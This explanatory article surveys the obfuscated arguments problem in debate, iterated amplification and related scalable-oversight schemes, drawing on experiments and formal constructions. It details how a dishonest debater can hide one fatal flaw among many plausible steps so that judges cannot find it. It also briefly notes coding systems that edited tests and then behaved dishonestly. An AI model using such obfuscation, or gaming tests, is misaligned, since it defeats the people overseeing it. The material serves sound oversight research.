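# Obfuscation in iterated amplification, recursive reward modeling and prover-verifier games

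## The obfuscated arguments problem and the schemes it may affect

An obfuscated argument is an argument for a false answer that contains a flaw none of the participants can locate with the computation they have, even if they know the answer is false. The term comes from research on AI safety via debate, a proposal to train AI systems by having two of them argue over a question in front of a judge. The judge is a human, or a model standing in for one, and the judge's verdict supplies the training signal. Debate is one of a family of schemes for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check unaided. Several of these schemes break a hard question into easier pieces, and a flaw can be hard to find in an argument with many pieces.

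### Why people need help to supervise AI systems

Developers can train an AI system most easily when a computer can check its work, such as a numerical answer, a formal proof, or code that must pass a set of tests. Many tasks have no such check. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent doing a research project in quantitative social science. The instructions leave many decisions open and many rules unstated, such as that the agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analyse whichever is most surprising. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly, and errors in supervision can have harmful effects. Li and colleagues point to coding systems that learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem, and that in some cases went on to act dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

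In *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this difficulty to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has a reason to give lazy and incorrect answers.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) order tasks by what a human can contribute. For some tasks, a human can demonstrate the right behaviour for the system to imitate. For others, the human cannot do the task but can recognise success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. In harder tasks, answers may have flaws too subtle for the human to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticisms and the replies to them may also be flawed. Debate lets this exchange continue until the human can decide.

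### How recursive debate works

In the basic game, two agents, usually copies of one model, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards winning. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Their prime-counting example shows why that might be so. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many primes lie below some enormous number. Alice gives a total for the whole range and another for the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob picks the part he disputes, and they go on until a single number remains. The judge then checks whether that number is prime. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty rounds, and apart from the final check the judge only has to add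 and subtract.

Recursive debate applies the same procedure to arguments in words. A debater supports a claim with a decomposition, a set of subclaims (or subquestions) whose answers together settle the original question. The opponent disputes one subclaim, and the next round is about that subclaim alone. The debate ends at a leaf, a subclaim simple enough for the judge to assess directly, and whoever wins there wins the debate. In the 2019 rules, each supporting argument had two to four subclaims, and the claim and its support had to fit into 250 characters.

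The judge therefore sees one path through a tree of claims that may be far too large to read. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Elizabeth Barnes stressed that a single transcript need not be convincing in itself. It is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side attacked the weakest point it could. If Bob can count the primes in any range, he will always send the debate into the half where Alice lied, but otherwise he has to guess.

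### What the debates on physics questions found

Barnes and colleagues tested debate with people in all the roles. Debaters who knew physics stood in for capable AI systems, and the judges knew much less physics. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. One debater defended the correct answer honestly and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

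Free-form debates did not work well enough, so the team fixed the rules one failure at a time. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the team introduced the fixed recursive structure. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. In one debate, a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice together with its air bubble in one branch of the argument and the ice alone in another, whichever was convenient. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment of the original statement. The copy does not know what happened later, so it cannot adapt its definition. A later rule deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next branch. An honest debater who knows where the mistake lies recovers the deduction on reaching it.

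One failure proved hard to fix. Barnes encountered an early case while debating both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe had the higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that the Bernoulli argument was wrong but could not say where. Under the rules at the time, an argument stood if the opponent could not point out a flaw in it.

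In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a general strategy that a dishonest debater could often use to build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. The debater starts with an answer to defend, true or not, and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would assert and be substantial enough to support the answer once assumed. The debater argues for the subclaim, argues that it implies the answer, and then treats these new claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to derive a false conclusion easily.

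To the judge, an obfuscated argument looks almost exactly like an honest one. Both are long, and a few errors would invalidate the conclusion of either. In both cases, one debater says that an error is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the whole argument, while the other says that there is very probably an error somewhere but cannot locate it. When the judge inspects individual steps, all of them are correct in an honest argument and nearly all are correct in a dishonest one.

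A judge cannot identify the dishonest debater by the length or complexity of an argument, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for honest arguments, and each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The widest disagreement at the leaves was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater there, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect.

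The honest debater can also try to persuade the judge that a flaw in this kind of argument would be easy to find, so that the opponent's failure to produce one counts as evidence that there is none. This doesn't help if the honest debater doesn't know whether a flaw would be easy to find, or believes it would be for reasons that won't fit into a debate. For example, someone who has solved hundreds of mechanics problems may sense that a certain approach makes things messy but be unable to justify that intuition to a layperson.

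There is little experimental evidence for this. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect; they had built a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them". When a reader of the 2020 post asked whether other experts had tried to find the hidden flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The physics debates make it plausible that skilled people can construct such arguments on ordinary questions. The case that such arguments are possible in principle rests on examples from mathematics, where one can prove how hard the flaw is to find.

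### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate over whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater says that it does, runs a primality test (a fast procedure that tells whether a number is prime without finding its factors), and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has none and picks a number X such that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to lie below or above it. The dishonest debater then offers two subclaims, that no prime factor is less than X and that none is greater than X.

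The honest debater knows that at least one of the subclaims is false, but reliably identifying which one would amount to knowing how to factor the number, since the same skill would work on ever smaller ranges until a factor turned up. The honest debater can therefore only reply that one of the two subclaims must be wrong. The dishonest debater can answer the primality proof in the same way, by claiming that it contains a mistake whose location is unknown. If both sides keep expanding their arguments, each dispute ends with a small claim that one debater calls true and the other calls very probably true. This claim is always true in the honest argument, and in the dishonest one it is false only in the rare case where the path happens to land on a factor.

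Barnes and Christiano do not believe that this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might well convince a judge that errors in a primality proof are much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048. If nobody then pointed out an error, that would be evidence for the proof, whereas a debater's failure to name a factor would prove nothing. One could also ban this kind of argument outright. They worry about practical cases where no such difference is visible, and they note that incorrect mathematical proofs have sometimes been accepted for years.

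Still, the example shows that proving an answer false is a different problem from finding the flaw in the argument for it. A primality test establishes with little computation that the dishonest answer is false, but finding where the dishonest argument goes wrong is vastly harder here.

### One false leaf among N

Barnes and Christiano's version in formal logic removes the number theory and leaves the mechanism. A debater has to defend a statement F, which is false. She picks some statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true, and she makes two claims:

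- A
- A ⇒ F (if A is true, then F is true)

The claims A and A ⇒ F together imply F, so the argument is logically valid. An implication is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. Because F is false, A ⇒ F is false exactly when A is true. One of the two claims is therefore false whether or not A is true, and nobody can tell which.

She now defends each claim by the same trick. For A she picks a new statement B, and for A ⇒ F a new statement C, each again about 50% likely and unsettled. The argument now has four leaves:

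- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

If A is true, both leaves that support A are true, because an implication with a true conclusion always holds, so the error is under A ⇒ F. If A is false, A ⇒ F is true, so the error is under A. The value of B or C then determines which leaf contains the error.

| A | Statement that decides | The one false leaf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
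| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

Exactly one leaf is false in every case. If A, B and C are independent coin tosses as far as the debaters know, each leaf has a one in four chance of being false.

This can continue for more than two rounds. Any statement P can be defended by taking a new statement D and claiming both D ⇒ P and (D ⇒ P) ⇒ P. If P is true, both claims are true. If P is false, exactly one is false, which is D ⇒ P when D is true and (D ⇒ P) ⇒ P when D is false. Each split passes the single error to one of the two new claims with equal probability and adds no new errors. After k rounds there are N = 2^k leaves, of which one is false, so any given leaf is true with probability 1 − 1/N. Ten rounds produce 1,024 leaves, each more than 99.9% likely to be true, and twenty rounds produce over a million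 leaves.

An honest opponent in a recursive debate has to choose a branch in every round. Without knowing A, B, C and the rest, he reaches the false leaf with probability 1/N. Random spot checks do little better, since an even chance of finding the error requires N/2 checks.

The probabilities at the leaves are themselves misleading because the errors depend on one another. With a large number N of leaves, each with an independent 1/N chance of being false, all of them would be true about 37% of the time. In this construction exactly one leaf is always false, and a judge who examines leaves one at a time cannot notice this.

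The construction does not protect a lie from an opponent who can determine on demand whether any statement is true. Such an opponent would check A, then B or C as needed, and so on down, reaching the false leaf after only k steps.

### Why the early theory gave more hope

The early theorems about debate assume debaters who play optimally. They use terms from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question, which is a rough stand-in for "feasible". A polynomial-time judge who reads a proposed solution can handle problems in NP, the class of problems whose correct solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues showed that the same judge, by judging a debate between such debaters, can answer any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems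 a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE includes counting the primes in an exponentially large range.

Cross-examination extended the result to NEXP, whose problems can have solutions that are exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A debater can expose inconsistencies in such a solution by questioning isolated copies of the opponent about any of its details, even though nobody writes the solution out in full. On this view, a judge could reward the truth whenever there was an argument whose individual steps a human could follow, however long the whole argument was.

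Both theorems assume debaters with unlimited computation, which nobody expected of real systems. Barnes and Christiano describe the hope that a trained model would have clever internal representations of problems whose human-readable arguments are exponentially long, and that debate would make it unpack only the disputed parts. They came to think this was overly optimistic. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA (Merlin-Arthur), where Merlin writes a proof of polynomial length and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, possibly using coin tosses. In practice, the judge can trust only conclusions supported by arguments short enough for the debaters to write out.

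A reader of the 2020 post suggested that each debater write a full argument in advance and that the opponent quote the faulty passage. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice, but that it can only handle problems in the complexity class MA. With enough computation to check that many steps, one could skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate a human check the written proof.

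The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how obfuscated arguments can cancel the efficiency gain of recursive debate. Suppose a computation has T steps, each of which an AI can do by intuition but a human could follow only as a further T steps. Writing everything out for the human takes about T² steps. Recursive debate is meant to take only about 2T, because Alice writes out the T steps, her opponent Bob disputes one, and Alice expands only that one. But if neither of them knows the answer to any step, Alice can fill in all T answers so that exactly one is wrong. Bob then has to expand every step to find the error, and the total returns to about T² steps.

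Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with pointing out in 2018 that optimal play in a debate can be computationally intractable. They claim a new observation, that a dishonest human arguing in ordinary language can often create such situations on purpose and in a form that is hard to tell from honest play.

They also think the restriction to MA would hurt outside mathematics. Experts can justifiably be 90% confident about far more questions than they could settle with a written argument that a layperson can verify step by step. A model may have the same kind of knowledge, based on a heuristic that worked throughout training. Barnes pointed out to Filan that a debater defending such a heuristic by the usual recursive method would have to remember how well it did on each portion of the training data, and an efficient learner will have discarded that information.

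The arguments that remain usable are those small enough to search completely and those robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws. Li and colleagues illustrate robustness with a claim that holds if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one with a single random pick. If she instead says that 50 do, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50. The argument from 66 papers has stability, which means that small errors in the answers to its subclaims don't change its conclusion. The logic construction above has no stability. Protocols published since 2025 build on this difference. *Avoiding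 Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes one that rejects all arguments from unstable decompositions, including true ones, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones.

### Four other schemes and three questions

Barnes and Christiano suspected from the start that the problem affected iterated amplification as well as debate. Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a human who answers hard questions by asking copies of the current model subquestions. In a comment on the 2020 post, Barnes described amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a decomposition that includes questions the model cannot answer.

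Recursive reward modeling trains an agent on evaluations that humans make with the help of assistants. These assistants were trained in the same way on easier evaluation tasks. For instance, a person assessing a long research report might have one assistant check its statistics and another check its sources.

Market making trains one model to predict what a judge will believe in the end, while a second model offers arguments that would change that belief. The method does not require anyone to split a claim into parts, and an objection matters only to the extent that it changes the judge's belief.

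A prover-verifier game trains a strong prover to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check, and trains the verifier to reject misleading ones. The game is meant to improve legibility, or how reliably a human or a weaker model can tell whether a solution is correct.

These schemes differ too much for a single verdict, but the same three questions apply to each. The first is who chooses the decomposition. A liar who chooses it can spread one error over a thousand leaves, and a human who chooses it might still accidentally produce subquestions the model can't answer. The second is who must locate the flaw. This may be an opponent, an assistant, the judge or nobody, and what matters is whether that participant has enough computation to succeed. The third is the default rule, which determines whether the scheme accepts the answer, rejects it or gives none when no participant has located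 a flaw.

Under the 2019 debate rules, each debater chooses how to decompose their own argument, and the judge accepts the argument unless the opponent shows where it is flawed. A dishonest debater can therefore win with a flawed argument if the opponent can't find the flaw, so the scheme loses soundness, the requirement that it reject incorrect answers however anyone argues for them. If the judge instead rejects any long argument that an opponent calls flawed, a dishonest opponent can defeat honest arguments by alleging an error that nobody can find. The scheme then loses completeness, the requirement that it accept correct answers honestly argued. Declaring a draw doesn't solve the problem either. Barnes told Filan that she was as worried about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about their winning, since a method whose debates mostly end in draws is unusable.

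## Iterated amplification when the subquestions cannot be answered

In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who is helped by copies of the model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed this for tasks that one person can neither do nor judge, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Unlike debate, the method has no opponent who tries to find flaws in an argument. Nobody in the basic scheme gains by lying, but it can still go wrong in much the same way as debate.

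### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model X, and write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team of H and several copies of X. To answer a question Q, H asks X a useful subquestion Q₁, uses the answer A₁ to choose the next subquestion Q₂, and continues for up to a fixed number k of subquestions. H then writes an answer A to Q.

Training runs four processes in parallel:

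1. H and X answer questions together, and the system records each session as a transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict which subquestions H asks and what final answer H gives.
3. H′ takes H's place, and the team of H′ and X answers many more questions.
4. X learns by supervised learning, which here means learning to reproduce the team's answer A from the question Q alone.

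H′ is meant to save people's time. It should need far less data than X because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, not how to solve whole tasks.

At first X answers at random, so H can correctly answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones that X can handle. X learns these answers too, and the range of questions it can answer grows. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H combines the subanswers, with no outside measure at any point.

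Iterated amplification assumes that H and several copies of X do better together than one copy of X does alone. Christiano and colleagues think that ten copies doing "10% better" than one would still provide a useful training signal, and that even a clumsy decomposition will work as long as the subanswers help at all. An obfuscated decomposition breaks this assumption because the subanswers make the team's answer worse.

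### Humans consulting HCH

Each pass through the loop adds one level of splitting. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described the process as a series of models. The first model imitates a person working alone, and the second imitates a person who can ask the first model subquestions, which amounts to a tree of depth two. After many repetitions, a single model should give the answers of a very deep tree.

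The ideal behind this is HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can ask further copies, and so on. In Barnes's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One copy looks up flight prices, another climates, and another travel restrictions, and each can delegate further. If everyone asks three subquestions, there are 59,049 people ten levels down.

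The case for trusting HCH is that it consists entirely of people trying to give a good answer. This argument about motives applies to X only if X gives the answers that the tree would give. Christiano and colleagues expect it to do so approximately, "if all goes well". They also point out that X learns only from questions and final answers, without seeing the tree, so it will generally develop its own procedure, perhaps a heuristic that treats the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, since solving the parts of an interesting problem independently can be very inefficient. It also means that X can be good at answering a question but bad at answering the subquestions that a person would split it into.

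### Barnes's version of the problem

Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post is almost entirely about debate. When a reader asked for more about amplification, Barnes pointed to decompositions with questions the model can't answer. According to Barnes, these are hard to catch because a tree that uses such a decomposition and gets the wrong answer can't always be distinguished from a tree that uses a good decomposition and gets the right answer, unless someone unpacks the entire tree.

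Barnes added that she was planning a post on this. A later reader could not find it among her posts and asked whether it was still a draft, and whether this problem was the main reason interest in amplification had declined. The thread contains no reply, and the post does not seem to have appeared, so her argument has to be worked out from a few lines. Researchers did not drop amplification altogether. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still describes it as a way to build a training signal for difficult problems.

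In the RSA-2048 example, suppose that H has never heard of primality tests and wants to know whether the number has any prime factors. H splits the range of possible factors into a lower and an upper part and asks whether each contains a factor. Further down the tree, H keeps splitting the ranges until each contains a single number, which H can test by division. HCH gets the answer right because somewhere in its astronomically large tree a person divides by a factor.

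X cannot get it right in this way unless it learns to factor. It can easily learn that small ranges contain no factor, which is true of nearly every range it will see. Given two ranges and the answer "no" for each, H concludes that the combined range has no factor either. X learns that answer for the larger range, and this repeats at each level until X learns that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. X is wrong at the top of the tree even though its error rate near the bottom is close to zero and H made no logical mistake.

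A good decomposition was available, but H didn't choose it. H could have asked whether a certain primality test is reliable and what result it gives for this number.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the same gap for debate. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, depends on training reproducing the result of a much longer idealised procedure. Expanding the whole debate would expose an obfuscated argument as false, but training with limited computation may not reach the same result. In amplification, the idealised procedure is HCH, and X falls short of HCH wherever X has to guess.

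### A calculation with N leaves

The formal-logic construction lets us quantify this. It supports a false statement F with N leaves, exactly one of which is false. Hardly anyone would split a question that way in good faith, but the arithmetic is the same for any tree with one hidden false leaf.

Suppose that X correctly denies F when asked directly, and then answers the 1,024 leaves of a tree. Each leaf is more than 99.9% likely to be true, so X answers "true" to all of them and is right about 1,023. The leaves together imply F, so the tree returns F, and the team of H and X gets the original question wrong.

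Process 4 then trains X on the team's answer, on the assumption that this answer is better than X's own, so X learns to assert F. If F later comes up as a subquestion of another question, X will pass the error on.

A natural alternative is to ask X for probabilities instead of yes or no. H might then multiply the probabilities of the leaves, as one does for independent events. The table shows the result for trees of different sizes. It also shows how often 50 random checks would find the false leaf, assuming a checker can settle any single leaf with enough effort.

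| Rounds of splitting | Leaves | Chance that a given leaf is true | Product of the leaf probabilities | Chance that 50 checks find the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 75% | 0.32 | certain |
| 5 | 32 | 96.9% | 0.36 | certain |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 0.37 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99.9999% | 0.37 | 0.005% |

The correct probability of F is zero in every row. The product is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which approaches 1/e (about 0.37) as the tree grows.

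A good argument can also produce an answer of 0.37, so that answer is not a reliable warning of a bad one. If a true conclusion depends on 1,024 steps, all of them correct, and X is about 99.9% sure of each, the product is again 0.37. H therefore can't reject F because of its low answer without also rejecting the true conclusion. X would have to be about 99.99% sure of every step for the honest argument to come out at 90%.

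Checking leaves at random barely helps to tell the two trees apart either. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a tree of 1,024 leaves is the bad one. If they check 50 random leaves and find nothing wrong, they should still think the chance is about 49%.

The multiplication ignores the dependence between the errors. In debate, Barnes and Christiano handled such dependence by conditioning each answer on the earlier ones. Faced with two claims that cannot both be true, a debater gives the first 50%, and the second 0% assuming that the first is true. Applied to all N leaves, this works out exactly:

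(N − 1)/N × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × … × 1/2 × 0 = 0

But the question about the last leaf now has to include the answers to the previous 1,023, whereas amplification was supposed to let independent copies of X work on small questions. H could instead condition at the first split and ask whether A ⇒ F holds assuming A is true. This question is short, but it is equivalent to asking whether F is true assuming A. X would say no because it already believes F is false. The tree then contributes nothing, and H is relying on X's opinion, which H cannot check.

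X could also decline to answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this by giving the debaters a third answer, "I don't know", which a dishonest debater replaces with a definite one. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, H similarly returned a "?" symbol whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. For example, when looking for the shortest path between two points in a network, H asked X for the first point along the path and returned "?" if that point was not next to the starting point.

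That catches a subanswer that fails a quick test. In the tree for F, all the answers fit together and each one is very probably right, so nothing triggers the "?". A stricter rule could make X abstain whenever it is less than certain, but then the honest argument with 1,024 steps would also return "?". As in debate, the default rule involves a trade-off between soundness and completeness. The scheme loses soundness if H builds on whatever X answers, and completeness if H gives up whenever a leaf is uncertain.

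### Where a bad decomposition comes from

A dishonest debater has a motive to choose subquestions that nobody can answer. In amplification, H chooses the subquestions, or H′ does so by imitating H. Neither is rewarded for making a false answer look good, so a bad decomposition must have another cause.

H may choose subquestions badly. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks are in carrying out a design described in a hundred-page document. They suggest letting H look at small parts of the document as needed, so H could reasonably ask of each page whether there is a serious problem. Suppose that X gives each page a 99% chance of being fine, but would predict that the design as a whole will probably fail because it resembles many designs that did. H does nothing unusual, and the tree reports no serious problem. Either one of the hundred answers is wrong and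 nobody knows which, or the problem lies in how two pages fit together, in which case every subanswer is right and H's final step is wrong.

H also has to guess which subquestions X can answer. H picks ones that look easier than the original, but a question that is easier for a person can be harder for X. Christiano and colleagues add the practical condition that the training questions must cover all the subquestions that come up, and they leave it to the system's designer to arrange this. If the designer gets it wrong, X will face subquestions unlike any it has trained on.

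The motive to deceive can return if developers change the training method. Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications, developers would learn a reward function from the team of H and X and then train X to maximise it. They also suggest that a very capable X might take over choosing the subquestions. With both changes, X decides how to split the question and gets more reward when the team likes the result. Training then favours decompositions whose leaves all look right, whether or not the conclusion is true, and unlike in debate, there is no opponent to challenge them.

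### Does the missing opponent make the problem milder?

There is some reason to think so, at least for the version that trains by imitation. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* remarked that an obfuscated argument has to spread the probability of error over many leaves, which is easy for prime factors but may often be hard, and perhaps recognisably so. If this is hard to do on purpose, an honest person should rarely do it by accident. Accidental errors should also cluster more, which makes them easier to find. H can also split the same question in several ways and compare the results, without anyone adapting their answers to survive the comparison.

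A reply in the same thread argues, however, that weak versions of the problem are common. They occur in any task of the form "find me the best X", because someone can give the best answer they have found so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. Searching a design for risks is one such task. The reply suggests testing most such cases by checking whether the answer changes when one side gets more resources. In amplification, that would mean asking the same question again with more subquestions or a deeper tree. This test would not help with factoring RSA-2048, where even a great deal of extra work turns up nothing.

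Barnes thought that debate and amplification have "basically the same set of limitations". She told Filan that a winning dishonest strategy in debate corresponds to a problem that amplification might have, and that if dishonest debaters can neither win nor force a draw, amplification should work. Debate is therefore the harsher test. She also said that if people wrongly find some arguments convincing, debate will have that problem and amplification might, with more chance of getting lucky under amplification. This is an analogy and not a proof. It mattered to her because she did not expect developers to train real systems by debate. She thought they would use something closer to amplification, which was easier to study through debate.

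*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* goes somewhat further in calling obfuscated arguments a significant vulnerability in "many recursive approaches". But its evidence that obfuscation emerges naturally comes from the physics debates, where half the participants were trying to defend wrong answers, so we can learn little from them about how often honest people produce obfuscated arguments by accident.

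The lack of an opponent also makes flaws harder to catch. In a debate, the opponent is rewarded for finding flaws, but in amplification no one has that job. H sees a question and k subanswers, and the copies of X see one subquestion each. An ordinary mistake that a debater would have pointed out at once can therefore go unnoticed, along with the obfuscated ones. So amplification by imitation probably produces fewer obfuscated trees than debate does, but it is worse at noticing flawed trees of any kind. Amplification trained by reward loses the first advantage and is still worse at noticing flaws.

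How often this happens is an empirical question, and it is harder to study in iterated amplification than in debate. Barnes explained that a debate needs two debaters and a judge, whereas a tree with 30 nodes needs 30 different people, because nobody may know more of the context than their own node provides.

### Knowledge without a checkable argument

The calculation assumed that X can tell that F is false without being able to say which leaf is wrong. This could happen under Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or computation. The other is learning from data and generalising, as when a doctor recognises an illness after seeing many cases. Debate and amplification check the first kind. The hope that this would be enough rests on the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that a large HCH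 tree could also work out much of what a model knows.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it might not help, because the tree might bear no relation to how the model arrives at the answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that learned a quick heuristic during training. A version of the heuristic's reasoning that a human could judge would be about as long as all the text the model trained on, so the model could never write it out.

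According to Barnes and Christiano, one condition for obfuscation to be a problem is that the model has learned rich concepts that let it answer the question quickly, but someone can construct an argument whose flaw those concepts don't help it find.

In amplification, H can be the one who constructs the awkward argument. H splits the question in ways that make sense to a person, but these divisions may not match the model's concepts. X is then like an experienced mechanic who can hear that an engine is about to fail but has to fill in a form that asks about each part separately.

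For the same reason, better decompositions only partly solve the problem. H could learn to avoid questions like those about ranges of factors. But if X learned something only from a pattern that held across millions of examples, there may be no good decomposition for H to find.

### Imitative generalisation

Christiano's proposed answer is learning the prior, which Barnes and others have called imitative generalisation. The method is meant to turn what a model has learned from data into something people can read, so that it can be cited in an argument.

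A prior is a judgment of how plausible a hypothesis is before one looks at the data. Neural networks have something like a prior built in, since they learn some patterns more readily than others. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Christiano's complaint that this is the "wrong universal prior, one that fails to really capture our beliefs". Barnes explained the problem to Filan with the example of a network trained on photographs of dogs in which every husky is standing on snow. The network may learn that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or that a husky is a picture with a lot of white in it. Both rules fit the training photographs perfectly, but only the first works for a husky on grass, and a person would know to prefer it without ever having heard of huskies.

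The method looks for a set of written instructions, z, that scores well on two counts. People judge how plausible the instructions are in themselves, and they also use them to label the training examples, where the correct label y for each picture x is already known. The search then looks for the z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where both probabilities come from human judgments, or from models that imitate them. The sum runs over all the training examples. The rule about snow and the rule about wolf-like dogs get the same sum, so the first term decides between them. People then use the winning instructions to label new pictures, and a model learns to imitate those labels. It never has to extend a pattern of its own to pictures on which nobody could check it, because people can label more of the new pictures whenever they want to.

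In amplification or debate, z would serve as a reference work. Barnes's example is a model that has learned from many physics problems that arguments from conservation of energy go wrong less often than arguments from forces. The system goes through the data once and writes this lesson into z, so it doesn't have to revisit the problems each time the matter comes up. A branch of the tree can then end either with a step of reasoning that a person can follow or with something recorded in z.

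This could help with F. If X denies F because of a pattern in the data, and z contains that pattern, then H has a reason to believe X's direct answer over the tree's. H might also learn from z that arguments of a certain form often contain hidden mistakes. But z would not make the leaves answerable, because no amount of data on other numbers will reveal which range contains a factor of RSA-2048.

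No usable version of the method exists. Barnes said in 2021 that she and Christiano had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, and that it just looked like the right direction. One difficulty is that the instructions "copy the output of this big neural network" would score extremely well on the training data. People would have to rate them as implausible enough for a more informative z to win, and such a z would have to exist. Plain text is probably not good enough for z, because writing out everything that the protein-folding system AlphaFold has learned would be hopelessly inefficient, and nobody would understand the result.

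A more promising form for z is a neural network with notes that explain what its parts do. The search would adjust the network and the notes together, so false notes should worsen the score. If a note says that a part detects pointed ears when it really detects boats, people who rely on it will label the dogs wrongly. But the notes would have to be good enough for a person to understand a large network, and writing such notes is close to the central unsolved problem of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

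Judging z is also circular. A useful z would be far too long for one person to read, so Barnes expects people to judge it using amplification or debate. They would then split the question "is z plausible?" into subquestions about its parts, and the models helping them may be unable to answer some of those. One false rule among thousands of sensible ones would be as hard to find as the false leaf in the tree for F.

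A commenter on *Notes on Learning the Prior* saw two ways such a system might still be safe. What people can read from z might cover so much that anything else the model detects makes too little difference to exceed the available safety margins. Otherwise, developers would need to make the model act only on the knowledge that people can read. The commenter thought this would require solving something like eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally takes to be true.

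## Experiments in answering questions by decomposition

Answering a question by splitting it up can fail for three reasons. A person or model may get a leaf question wrong that they could have got right, for example by misreading a quotation. Context may be lost between the parts, so that each answer is sensible on its own but wrong given the rest. Or the decomposition may contain subquestions that nobody involved can answer, as when H asks X which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. More care at the leaves fixes the first problem and longer excerpts help with the second, but neither helps with the third. Nearly all the experimental evidence is about the first two problems.

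### Judging arguments one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only a small part of it. The arguments were about Roger Ebert film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, which the expert had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The same expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges then saw single steps and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given the evidence for it.

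At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step in its tree passed a threshold. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the largest trees, which had 4.2 steps on average, Ought's best setting accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose that setting after seeing the data, and the results were very sensitive to the choice. Another setting, which took the 25th percentile of the judgments on each step and required it to exceed 50%, accepted 12 true claims and nine false ones.

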